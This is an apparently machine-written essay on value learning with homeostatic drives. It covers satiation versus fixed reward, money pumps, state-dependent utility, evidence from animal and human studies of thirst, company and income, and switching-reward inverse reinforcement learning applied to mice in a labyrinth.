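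Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient test that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* points out that a failure can reveal an insufficient state representation, though the test doesn't identify the missing variable. It also needs a known environment and a list of acceptable policies, which is more than most value learners have. Most value learners never run such a test. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective and observe that many reward models take a single transition as input. The designers of these models have assumed a Markov reward, usually without saying so.

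### What the rewriting leaves open

Even if we write the reward as $r(x,u)$, a learner still has to infer the value of $u$. A learner that leaves $u$ out makes the same mistake as the household assistant did about the noon sandwich, and the reward it fits also depends on how often the person happened to be hungry when the offers came.

Suppose the reward for accepting a sandwich, relative to declining, is 2 when a person is hungry and −2 when they are full. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they accept 88% of the time when hungry and 12% when full. If they were hungry at three quarters of the recorded offers, the overall acceptance rate is 69%, and a learner without $u$ fits a reward of 0.8. If the assistant then starts offering sandwiches every hour, and the person is hungry at only a quarter of the offers, they accept 31%. The learner still predicts 69%, because its fitted reward depended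 partly on the old meal schedule.

An assistant that reads hunger correctly at one moment must also account for how its own actions change it. With the squared drive and two-unit sandwiches of the earlier example, someone 4 units short gets a reward of 12 from the first sandwich, 4 from the second and −4 from the third, for a total of 12. A planner that has the exact reward function but treats hunger as constant would calculate a total of 36. A system that replans before each action can use the latest estimate of $u$ immediately, whereas a trained policy that never had $u$ as an input would need retraining.

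Rewriting a drive as a fixed utility over a larger state keeps the main attraction of homeostatic goals, which is negative feedback. Success at getting food lowers the value of more food, so other goals take over. This happens whether one describes the reward as changing over $x$ or as fixed over $(x,u)$, just as a thermostat still turns the heating off if someone describes its rule as a fixed function of temperature.

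But the form $r(x,u)$ does not by itself produce homeostatic feedback. If $u$ counts past doses of a drug, and each dose makes the next one more valuable, $r$ is still a fixed function over a larger state, but each dose strengthens the drive for another instead of weakening it. Any case for homeostatic agents therefore has to rest on the shape of the function. Whether people's wants have that shape is a separate, empirical question, and the case for the homeostatic human model depends on it.

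### Four ways for a want to weaken

People stop wanting things for different reasons, and $r(x,u)$ has a different place for each. The table gives one test for each.

| Kind of change | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Offer a meal, offer the same meal again at once, and offer it once more after six hours without food | The value falls and then recovers |
| Diminishing returns | Offer a tenth tin of soup to someone with nine in the cupboard, and again a week later with all nine still there | The tin is worth a little, and about the same little, both times |
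| Changed taste | After a bad case of food poisoning from tuna, offer a hungry person tuna or an equally filling cheese sandwich | Only the tuna has lost value, and hunger doesn't restore it |
| Set-point shift | Let someone eat freely until they stop, with different foods, every week for several months | The stopping point moves for all the foods and stays there |

A fixed reward can represent diminishing returns, because the tins are part of the outside situation. Representing satiation requires $u$, but the function $r$ stays the same. A change in taste changes $r$, and a set-point shift changes one of its parameters, the level that counts as enough.

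These tests can mislead. Someone who takes up running will eat more each day, but if they still stop at the same fullness, their energy is running down faster and their set point hasn't moved. If the set point were tested with tuna alone, a shift in it would look the same as a new taste for tuna, which is why the test in the table uses different foods.

Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether satiation changes a person's reward, as when someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another. In their formalism, the answer depends on the learning method, because anything the method cannot separate from preference appears as a change of reward. By this definition, eating lunch changes a person's reward function if their assistant can't detect hunger, but not if it can.

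Mathematically, one could also include tastes and set points in $u$. But Carroll and colleagues note that enlarging the state does not settle which of a person's evaluations counts for a want like Alice's wish to be refused fast food.

### Can a trader exploit someone who gets hungry?

Decision theorists distrust preferences that flip back and forth because they can expose a person to a *money pump*, or Dutch book: a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the person worse off for certain. Hunger seems to make people vulnerable to this. Suppose a person has a spare sandwich at one o'clock, just after lunch. They are too full to want it, so they sell it to a trader for $1. At six they are hungry and would pay up to $8 for a sandwich, so they buy the same one back for $5. They now have the sandwich they started with and $4 less. If this happens every day, it costs them $1,460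 a year.

The person made a mistake at one o'clock, and it was to price the sandwich by their appetite at that moment. Someone who expects to be hungry at six compares whole plans:

- Keep the sandwich and eat it at six: $8.
- Sell it for $1, buy it back for $5 and eat it: $4.
- Sell it for $1 and go without: $1.

The person keeps the sandwich. In Bellman's equation, eating it now has a negative reward, but having it in the bag has a high value because value includes later rewards. The person should refuse any price below $5 minus what they would pay to avoid carrying the sandwich all afternoon. If they would pay more than $4 to avoid that, selling the sandwich and buying it back is the best plan, and the trader's profit is a fee for storing it.

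According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, expected-utility maximizers who use foresight avoid exploitation even over an infinite series of offers. A planner with a fixed $r(x,u)$, a correct model of how $u$ changes and exponential discounting is such an agent. Foresight blocks the standard money pump, but the same work describes other versions that can exploit agents with cyclic preferences even when they use foresight.

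Wants that come and go need not be circular. *Consistencies as meta preferences* discusses a well-known example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes time on taxi rides. But a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose takes the same rides for good reasons. The preferences look circular only because the description leaves out the day of the week. Cycles of dieting and overeating are harder to justify, because the person would like to stop a later self from carrying out its plan.

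Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, show that competition protects consumers from many forms of exploitation even if they mispredict their own behaviour, though a monopolist could exploit them. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later. The 2007 result assumes time-separable preferences, meaning that what someone consumes in one period doesn't affect the value of consumption in another. Satiation violates this assumption. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition, effective consistency, under which a consumer with changing tastes can't trade herself into poverty in a market. This leaves open whether ordinary appetites satisfy that condition.

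The charge of exploitability is therefore a poor reason to model people with a fixed reward. It is a better reason to worry about an assistant that tracks a person's current wants but doesn't model how those wants return. Such an assistant makes the exploited person's mistake for them. For example, it might sell the food in their pantry after every lunch because they are no longer hungry.

### Beliefs and values become harder to separate

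Letting utility depend on a person's condition makes it harder to learn what they value from their choices, a problem decision theorists have worked on for decades. Someone who packs a sandwich for the afternoon may think they're likely to get hungry, or may think it unlikely but expect to be miserable if it happens. Their choice depends on probability times value, so a learner can infer only the product from it.

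Suppose Ana thinks she has a 50% chance of being hungry. Packing the sandwich would gain her 1 unit of utility if she is hungry and lose her 1 if she isn't. Ben puts his chance at 20%, and packing the sandwich would gain him 4 units if he is hungry and lose him 1 if he isn't. Both are indifferent about packing it, because the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.5 units for Ana and 0.8 for Ben). If everything else, including money, also matters four times as much to Ben as to Ana when they are hungry, they will make the same choice in every bet about the afternoon.

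In general, let $p(s)$ be the probability of condition $s$ and $v(s,o_s)$ the utility of the outcome $o_s$ that the person gets in that condition. For any positive numbers $c(s)$,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,v(s,o_s)=\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{c(s)}\,\bigl[c(s)\,v(s,o_s)\bigr]$$

Once the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the right-hand side describes a person who has different beliefs and values but makes the same choices. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every condition, which is again a fixed utility. The assumption is useful because it lets us infer a person's beliefs from their bets, but it is doubtful for hunger, since ten dollars may matter more to someone who needs to buy dinner.

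The ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner only predicts choices and the person's beliefs don't change. It matters when an assistant has more accurate beliefs than the person. Suppose the assistant has a good forecast that the chance of hunger is 30%. Packing the sandwich subtracts 0.7 in utility for both Ana and Ben, but it adds an expected 0.3 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben, so the assistant should pack it only for Ben. The assistant could not have distinguished Ana from Ben using any record of the choices they made under their old beliefs.

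Additional evidence can help separate people's beliefs from their utilities. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives both together by adding the person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. One could ask Ana and Ben whether they would pack the sandwich if they knew they had an even chance of being hungry. Ana would still be indifferent, while Ben would clearly prefer to pack it, and these answers would make it possible to infer their actual beliefs from their actual choices. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that this method depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique answer. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes combine a condition with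 an outcome, such as "hungry with a sandwich" or "full without one". The economist Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which condition occurs. Someone who has a snack at two to avoid being hungry at three reveals something about how they value being hungry compared with being full.

A value learner that can talk to people could ask them such questions, although they may not answer hypothetical ones accurately. But Carroll and colleagues note that reward learning methods generally treat people as fully informed and only randomly mistaken. Errors of belief then end up in the learned reward. Such a method can infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, and could likewise conclude that someone who always underestimates their afternoon hunger doesn't much mind being hungry.

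## Which human wants satiate

There is good evidence that a few human wants work as homeostatic drives, but little evidence for most others. A drive model assumes more than that people stop wanting food after a large meal. It also assumes that the body defends a particular level, that too much is as unwelcome as too little, and that food and water are rewarding because they bring relief. For the model to cover more than eating and drinking, something similar must also hold for company, money and the other things people pursue.

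### Warmth, food and water

Hungry rats work harder for food than well-fed ones. Experimenters measure this with a progressive ratio schedule, in which each portion requires more lever presses than the one before, and they record the number required when the rat gives up. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which both hunger and bigger portions raised that number. A drive model predicts both results, but so does a simpler rule that multiplies portion size by hunger. Two other experiments they discuss reveal more about how regulation works.

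Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In 1980, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive signal followed by an injection of ethanol every day for eight days, and measured their temperature over the two hours after each injection. On the first day it fell well below normal, but the drop shrank over the following days until it disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. After four days of signals without ethanol, this response had weakened, and the next injection again lowered their temperature.

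This is good evidence that rats defend a temperature and can learn to do so before it changes. It is weaker evidence about wants, because warming up is a reflex. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated rat learns to warm itself rather than do nothing because warming keeps it closer to its set point over the next 24 hours. But ordinary conditioning of a reflex, with no reward involved, could produce the same temperatures. Their model also predicts that a rat will learn to press a lever for heat when it gets a signal that cold is coming. Observing this would be evidence about wants, but they present it only as a prediction.

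McFarland's 1969 experiment on thirst involved choices. Two groups of thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink of water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The drinking group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down and stopped. The tube group never took up the yellow key, although pecking it would have relieved their thirst. When McFarland divided the water between mouth and stomach in various proportions, the animals stopped at the same total regardless of the proportion. Water had to reach the mouth for the animals to keep pecking, but it satisfied their thirst by either route.

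Keramati and Gutkin reproduce both results by computing reward from the water an animal senses, while updating its need state with the water it actually gets. Suppose an animal with the squared drive of the earlier examples is 10 units short and already knows what the key delivers. If each peck brings one unit by mouth, the reward is 19 for the first peck and 1 for the tenth, and would be −1 for an eleventh. If half of each unit goes straight to the stomach, these rewards become 9.75, 0.75 and −0.25. The animal stops after ten units in both cases, but it pecks more slowly in the second because each peck seems worth less. If all the water goes to the stomach, pecking has no reward from the start.

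Pecking on the yellow key therefore rose as the animals learned that it gave water, then fell as their thirst eased. According to Keramati and Gutkin, classical reinforcement learning explains only the rise and classical models of homeostasis explain only the fall. Pecking on the green key also fell, but because the key had stopped working. After a day without water, the animals would presumably go back to the yellow key and ignore the green one. A value learner that saw only the two declines could easily assume they had the same cause.

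Researchers dispute whether body weight has a set point. Settling-point theories hold that weight settles where the influences on eating and energy use balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are equivalent, because an energy function can be defined whose lowest point is wherever the system settles. This works as long as the influences stay the same. If a bakery opens downstairs and someone's weight settles four kilos higher, only a model with a fixed set point predicts that they will lose the added weight.

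### Rewards that meet no bodily need

Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. It lost influence partly because animals would work for things that met no bodily need. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn a maze for water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. In 1953, Robert Butler shut monkeys in a closed box and found that they learned which of two coloured doors to push for a short look at the room outside. A year later, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains so that pressing a lever delivered a weak current, and some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour.

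Psychologists can always save the theory by adding drives for sweetness and curiosity, but these drives predict nothing new if they are inferred only from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A curiosity drive would need some level that falls in a dull box and recovers after enough looking.

Keramati and Gutkin amend the drive model by treating taste as an estimate of the coming relief, which explains why saccharin is rewarding. The estimate may come from experience or from evolution. An animal that learned it should unlearn it after enough saccharin. Keramati and Gutkin cite a 2012 study by Beeler and colleagues, which found that taste without nutrition does not keep food reinforcing. An inherited estimate could last for life.

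The repair still doesn't explain why well-fed rats readily drink saccharin in ordinary taste tests. Under the repair, an animal at its set point should refuse saccharin, because the energy it expects would take it past that point. To account for the drinking, the model needs the taste bonus described earlier, a part of the reward that depends on no deficit. Animals also use estimates other than taste. Keramati and Gutkin cite work by de Araujo and colleagues (2008), in which mice that could not taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water for its calories.

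Tasty food still fills the stomach. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that starts 50 units below its set point and has only very palatable food eats past that point but then levels off. A view of the next room adds nothing to any regulated quantity, so a bonus for looking would be as large at the hundredth look as at the first. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not cover novelty or social rewards, because it applies only where a regulatory system exists. It does not obviously cover brain stimulation either. Perhaps the current imitates the brain's reward signal and so bypasses the need state, which would explain why the rats kept pressing even though they did not need the current.

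### Company

The case for a regulated social need has become much stronger, at least in mice, since Keramati and Gutkin wrote that in 2014. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days and then reunited them. They used females because males fight or mate after isolation. Mice of all six strains spent more time in contact after being alone, and the increase was larger after longer isolation. The effect stopped growing after the fifth day, and one hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. Isolated mice were no more anxious than the others and no more interested in objects, so general restlessness does not explain the result.

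The team also found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger and thirst. Isolation neurons are active while a mouse is alone. When the researchers switched them on with light, mice that already had company sought more of it. Mice also avoided the place where these neurons were switched on, as one would expect if the state is unpleasant. Reunion neurons become active when a companion returns, and they connect directly to the isolation neurons, probably inhibiting them. Switching on the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less contact and had no effect on mice that had not been alone. Silencing them did not increase contact, so either the method missed some of the cells or mice have other ways of detecting that they have had enough contact.

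All this looks very much like a drive, but the levelling off after five days doesn't fit Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which each further unit of deficit adds more drive than the last. Either the deficit stops growing or the formula does not correctly describe the desire for company.

Mice appear to judge whether they have company largely by touch. After three days behind a perforated divider through which they could hear and smell their sisters, mice were about as eager for contact as those that had been completely alone. In the strain most sensitive to isolation, mice that ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth sought less contact afterwards, but mice that ran through a bare tunnel did not. The sensation of touch alone thus relieved part of their need, whereas the sensation of drinking rewarded McFarland's thirsty animals without relieving their thirst. A social drive can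 therefore fall without any company, so a low drive does not prove that an animal has what it was missing.

Researchers disagree about what isolation does to appetite. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice lost weight and that stimulating one pathway from the isolation neurons made mice eat less, which fits the drive model's prediction that one need suppresses another. But *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* (2025) found that isolated mice ate more, and that those that ate the most showed the strongest preference for company.

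There is much less evidence from humans. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 healthy, sociable adults spend ten hours alone without social media, email or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. On both evenings, they viewed pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers in a brain scanner. After isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier. On a 100-point scale, craving for company averaged 66 after isolation, though it varied a good deal between people, and craving for food averaged 80 after the fast.

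The brain results are less clear than the title suggests. A midbrain area involved in craving responded more to food pictures after fasting than after isolation. It responded more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting, but only when the researchers limited the analysis to the parts most sensitive to reward and novelty. The clearest change from an ordinary day was a weaker response to food after isolation, rather than a stronger response to what people lacked. The team also trained a program to tell food pictures from flowers using the brain activity of fasting participants. The program could tell social pictures from flowers with 54 percent accuracy after isolation, compared with 53 percent on the ordinary day.

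The experiment also measured only how craving grows. The researchers did not establish how much contact, or what kind, would end the craving, according to NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), a summary from a US government centre for health research.

Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, had 30 women each spend three eight-hour days in a comfortable room: one without food, one without contact and one with both. On the day with both, each woman had four meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family. The meals kept hunger from rising, but the desire for contact still grew despite the calls, about two-fifths as fast as in isolation. Two hours of conversation may be too little, or a call may be a poor substitute for someone in the room. Going without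 food also affected hunger almost twice as much as going without company affected loneliness. The same team followed 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown and found that days alone lowered energy only in people who lived alone or were very sociable. If the desire for company has a set point, it probably differs a lot from person to person.

Long-term loneliness fits the model less well. In Tomova's experiment, people who had been lonelier to begin with craved company less after ten hours alone, and their midbrain response was weaker. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* (2022) takes this as a sign that the response changes when isolation becomes chronic. If the want for company were a simple drive, a longer shortage should make it stronger. The lonelier participants may have adjusted to a lower set point, or they may have wanted less company all along. Tomova and colleagues recruited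 only people with fairly low loneliness scores, so the result is weak evidence about severe loneliness.

### Chosen goals and money

*Where Does Value Come From?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) extends set points far beyond the body. It suggests that people adopt new ones as they learn, for things like financial stability, moral worth or physical health, and then act to close the gap between where they are and where they want to be. On this view, a student chooses a career by deciding to become a lawyer, rather than by comparing the total reward of every possible future. She then studies for exams and turns down some invitations because that brings her closer to her goal. People feel satisfied when they reach such a goal and frustrated when they meet an obstacle.

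One of their examples doesn't fit the drive formula well. Birds take more risks when foraging at dusk, because they need enough reserves to survive a cold night. With the squared drive, a bird that is 10 units short prefers a guaranteed four units to a coin flip between eight and nothing. But if it needs six units to live until morning, only the coin flip gives it a chance. Goals like this have a threshold, and falling just short can be as bad as getting nothing.

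It's also unclear what happens when the student qualifies as a lawyer. She stops studying for the exam, and the want doesn't return by evening as hunger would. She may then try to become a partner in her firm. If she replaces each goal she reaches with a higher one, her behaviour over twenty years will look like an unlimited want for status. Juechems and Summerfield's proposal allows for her to stop at qualifying or to keep setting higher goals. Their article is an opinion piece that reinterprets existing findings.

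Income offers a more direct test, because a set point for financial stability suggests that happiness should stop rising once people have enough. In 2010, Kahneman and Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness levelled off at about $75,000 a year, based on more than 450,000 responses to a US survey. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed US adults, who were prompted on their phones at random moments to rate how they felt. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

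Killingsworth and Kahneman later reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) traces much of the disagreement to the survey questions. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the data could separate the unhappy from the rest but not the happy from the very happy. In Killingsworth's data, they found that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent. They suggest that the remaining causes of these people's unhappiness may be heartbreak, bereavement or depression, which money does little to relieve. If so, the plateau isn't satiation, because these people still have unmet wants.

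Even this smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took its threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it. When he let the data determine the shape, a flattening curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line, and there were few data above $200,000. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object to interpreting the results causally. The least happy people at $50,000 and at $200,000 are different people, so comparing them does not show what a raise would do for either group.

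*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 people of varied incomes with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people. The wealthy were more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000 a year. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. Momentary feelings vary much less with income. In the joint paper, median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* (2022) reviews several studies that find no link between income and daily happiness.

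A logarithm has diminishing returns but no set point. On Killingsworth's line, an extra $10,000 adds about seven times as much happiness at an income of $25,000 as at $200,000, but it always adds some. A fixed reward can represent this.

The same line could also come from wants that all satiate. Suppose each of a person's wants adds one point of happiness when met and nothing after that. The cheapest costs $10,000 a year to meet, the next another $20,000, the next another $40,000, and so on. An income of $10,000 then buys one point, $30,000 buys two, $70,000 three, $150,000 four and $310,000 five. Happiness rises by roughly a point each time income doubles, even though every want has a limit, because there is always another want to spend money on. Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work* describes a 2025 study by Killingsworth that fits this picture. Across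 more than 1.8 million reports, happiness outside work rose with income, but happiness at work did not. He suggests that people can buy a better holiday but can't pay their boss to be nicer.

Averages could also hide individual plateaus if each person has enough at a different income. Following the same people after a windfall would be a better test. Arslan mentions a 2020 study of Swedish lottery players by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, in which winners of large prizes stayed more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. That counts against the idea that people's set points quickly rise to cancel any gain, but it does not show whether the winners wanted more.

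For a household assistant, it is therefore reasonable to assume that money has diminishing returns and that the desire for a sandwich satiates. The table sorts the wants by the evidence so far.

| Want | Best current description | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Regulated | McFarland's animals stopped at the same total whether water reached the mouth or the stomach |
| Warmth | Regulated | Rats learned to offset the chill from ethanol before it came |
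| Food | Regulated, but taste can raise the stopping point | Hungrier rats pay a higher price for food; Keramati and Gutkin need a taste bonus to explain overeating |
| Company | Regulated in female mice, and probably in people | Liu and colleagues observed both the need and its satisfaction; the human studies mainly show craving after isolation |
| Money | Diminishing without a known limit | Killingsworth found the same logarithmic slope above and below $80,000, but the data compare different people |
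| Chosen goals, such as a career | Not known to satiate | Juechems and Summerfield propose set points, but a new goal may replace each one that a person reaches |
| Novelty | Not known to satiate | Butler's monkeys worked for a look outside; nobody has identified a regulated quantity behind it |
| Brain stimulation | Not known to satiate | Olds and Milner's rats pressed for current that met no bodily need |
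| Status, or the safety of one's children | Not known to satiate | None of these studies tested either want directly |

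## Inferring changing needs from behaviour

Even for food, where the evidence for a drive is good, a value learner usually has data only on what a person does. Inference is easiest when the data also show when the person is hungry. Suppose that over twenty hours a person eats in all ten hungry hours and in none of the ten sated ones. A stationary model, which uses a single probability of eating for every hour, fits best when that probability is 50%. The usual measure of fit is log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to what happened, and values closer to zero are better. The stationary model scores $20\ln 0.5\approx-13.9$, while a model that puts the chance of eating at 95% in hungry hours and 5% in sated ones scores $20\ln 0.95\approx-1.0$.

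The second model has an extra parameter, though, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for them:

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $\ln L$ the log-likelihood. Lower scores are better. The state-dependent model still does much better, scoring 8.0 against 30.7.

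A learner normally can't observe hunger. If it can label each hour after the fact, it can fit any record of meals, even one generated by coin flips, by labelling every hour with a meal "hungry" and every other hour "sated". It therefore needs a rule that predicts hunger from earlier hours. Suppose hunger comes and goes in five-hour blocks, and the learner's rule gives hunger a 16% chance of switching on or off each hour.

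| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability for every hour | 1 | −13.9 | 30.7 |
| Hunger known | 2 | −1.0 | 8.0 |
| Hunger hidden, in five-hour blocks | 3 | −9.6 | 28.3 |
| Hunger hidden, changing at random every hour | 3 | −13.9 | 36.7 |

Most of the advantage disappears once the learner has to guess when hunger starts and stops. If hunger has no pattern over time, modelling it as a hidden state gives worse results than leaving it out.

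### Modes, rewards and a rule for switching

Inverse reinforcement learning with switching rewards is a larger version of this example. At each step $t$ the person or animal is in a hidden mode $z_t$. Each mode has its own reward function $r_z$, and a transition rule gives the probability of moving from one mode to another. Within a mode, the probability of each action is

$$\pi_z(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q_z(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_z(s,a')}}$$

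where $Q_z(s,a)$ is the value, under reward $r_z$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. With two actions this has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula.

Estimating all this looks circular. A learner that knew the modes could fit a reward to the steps in each one, and a learner that knew the rewards could tell which mode suits each step. The standard way out is an algorithm called expectation-maximization, which alternates between the two:

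1. Guess a reward for each mode and a transition rule.
2. Using those guesses, calculate how probable each mode is at each step, given the steps before and after it.
3. Refit each reward, weighting every step by the probability that it belongs to that mode, and refit the transition rule.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

In the hidden-hunger model, later behaviour can change the estimate of whether the person was hungry earlier. Suppose they eat for five hours in a row and then skip an hour. Based on the record up to that point, the probability that they are sated in the skipped hour is 79%. That estimate rises to 94% if they skip the next hour too, but falls to 47% if they eat, because the skipped hour is then about as likely to be a lapse by a hungry person as a short spell of being full.

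The algorithm returns numbered modes without names, and it can settle on a poor solution, so researchers run it from several starting guesses. The value $Q_z$ uses the reward $r_z$ for every future step, so the model assumes that a hungry person plans as if they will always be hungry. It will therefore overestimate the hunger of someone who eats a large breakfast because they expect to miss lunch. All four methods below make this assumption, including one in which the reward drifts instead of switching.

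### Mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have tried all four methods on the same recordings, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a branching maze with 127 nodes and up to four possible moves at each. Ten of them were short of water and could drink at a port at one end of the maze, but only once every 90 seconds. Ten others had no water restriction and no access to a port. Because the groups differed both in thirst and in whether they could drink in the maze, it is hard to attribute any difference between them to thirst alone.

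Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift. They write it as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps":

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each map $u_k$ gives a reward for every node, and each weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ changes a little from one second to the next. The algorithm alternates between fitting the maps with the weights fixed and fitting the weights with the maps fixed. For a twenty-second trip, two maps and their weights take 294 parameters, while a separate reward for every node at every second would take 2,540.

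They used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. This also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse. They fitted the model to 80 percent of the selected trips and tested it on the rest. For the thirsty mice, they found a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other group, they found a home map and an "explore" map, which had reward spread over much of the maze. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

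However, all the trips in a group share weights. The learned reward depends on how many seconds ago the mouse set off, so it is a schedule, much like the household assistant's reward for food at noon. At second ten, the model assigns the same reward function to a mouse that has just drunk and a mouse that took a wrong turn.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the drift with jumps between modes, where the chance of each jump depends only on the current mode. On the same trips, their method predicted held-out behaviour better than drifting weights did for both groups of mice, and two modes gave the best BIC for each group. They suggest that motivation is better described as changing in steps, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. They designed their simulated agent to switch in steps,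 and in that simulation their method did better even with a single reward, so part of its lead comes from a better way of solving for the reward. They also ran each labyrinth model ten times and kept the run that scored best on the test trips, which inflates the result somewhat.

Both studies used short, similar trips. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut the raw recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 stretches of 500 steps. Their method, SWIRL, adds two kinds of memory. The chance of changing mode depends on where the mouse is, and the reward within a mode can depend on the previous node as well as the current one. They settled on three modes, which they call water, home and explore. The version with both kinds of memory predicted the held-out fifth of the data best, though rewards that depended on the last four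 nodes fitted better still. In explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaching the port is worth 0.7, staying there 0.4 and leaving it 1.0, which is about what one would expect when the port gives nothing more for 90 seconds.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent neural network to select which information to keep from the record. The network updates a summary at each step and estimates the mode from it. They first tested this method, PRISM, on a simulated agent whose chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points with every barrier it hits, up to 90 percent. The estimated mode followed the hidden count of barriers. This is encouraging for inferring needs, since satiation also builds up over many events.

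On the 238 labyrinth stretches, a model with a single reward had an average log-likelihood of −0.87 per step, equivalent to giving the mouse's actual move a probability of 42%. Guessing among four moves would give 25%. PRISM scored −0.76 with two modes (47%) and −0.65 with three (52%), and SWIRL scored −0.73 (48%).

PRISM's lead over SWIRL is doubtful. As Sheng and colleagues describe the network, its input at each step includes the action that the model is supposed to predict. If there were four modes and each always made a different one of the four moves, a network given the move could pick the matching mode every time and get a perfect score without predicting anything. Something like this may be why the score keeps improving as they add modes, reaching −0.52 with six. When they replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, another kind of neural network, three modes scored −0.87,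 no better than a single reward.

Even so, four teams' methods all show that one reward over positions in the maze fits these mice poorly. A poor fit was almost inevitable for the thirsty mice, because the value of the port depends on when it last gave water, and a mouse's position doesn't record that. The single-reward models in these comparisons used only the position and the move. A fixed reward with a 90-second timer in its state might close much of the gap in fit, just as one bit of memory was enough for the person who wanted exactly one lunch.

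### What a mode might be

Zhu and colleagues call the two modes of the thirsty mice "thirsty" and "tired". In the first, the mouse takes the shortest route to the port, and in the second it heads for the entrance and stays there. The researchers based these names on their interpretation of the routes, and nobody measured how tired a mouse was. Ashwood and colleagues use the name "home" for behaviour much like the "tired" mode.

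The timing also fits satiation poorly. Home overtook the water port about six seconds into a trip, and each mouse made over a hundred trips that night. A water-deprived mouse is unlikely to have drunk its fill in six seconds. Even a thirsty mouse would leave once the port was empty.

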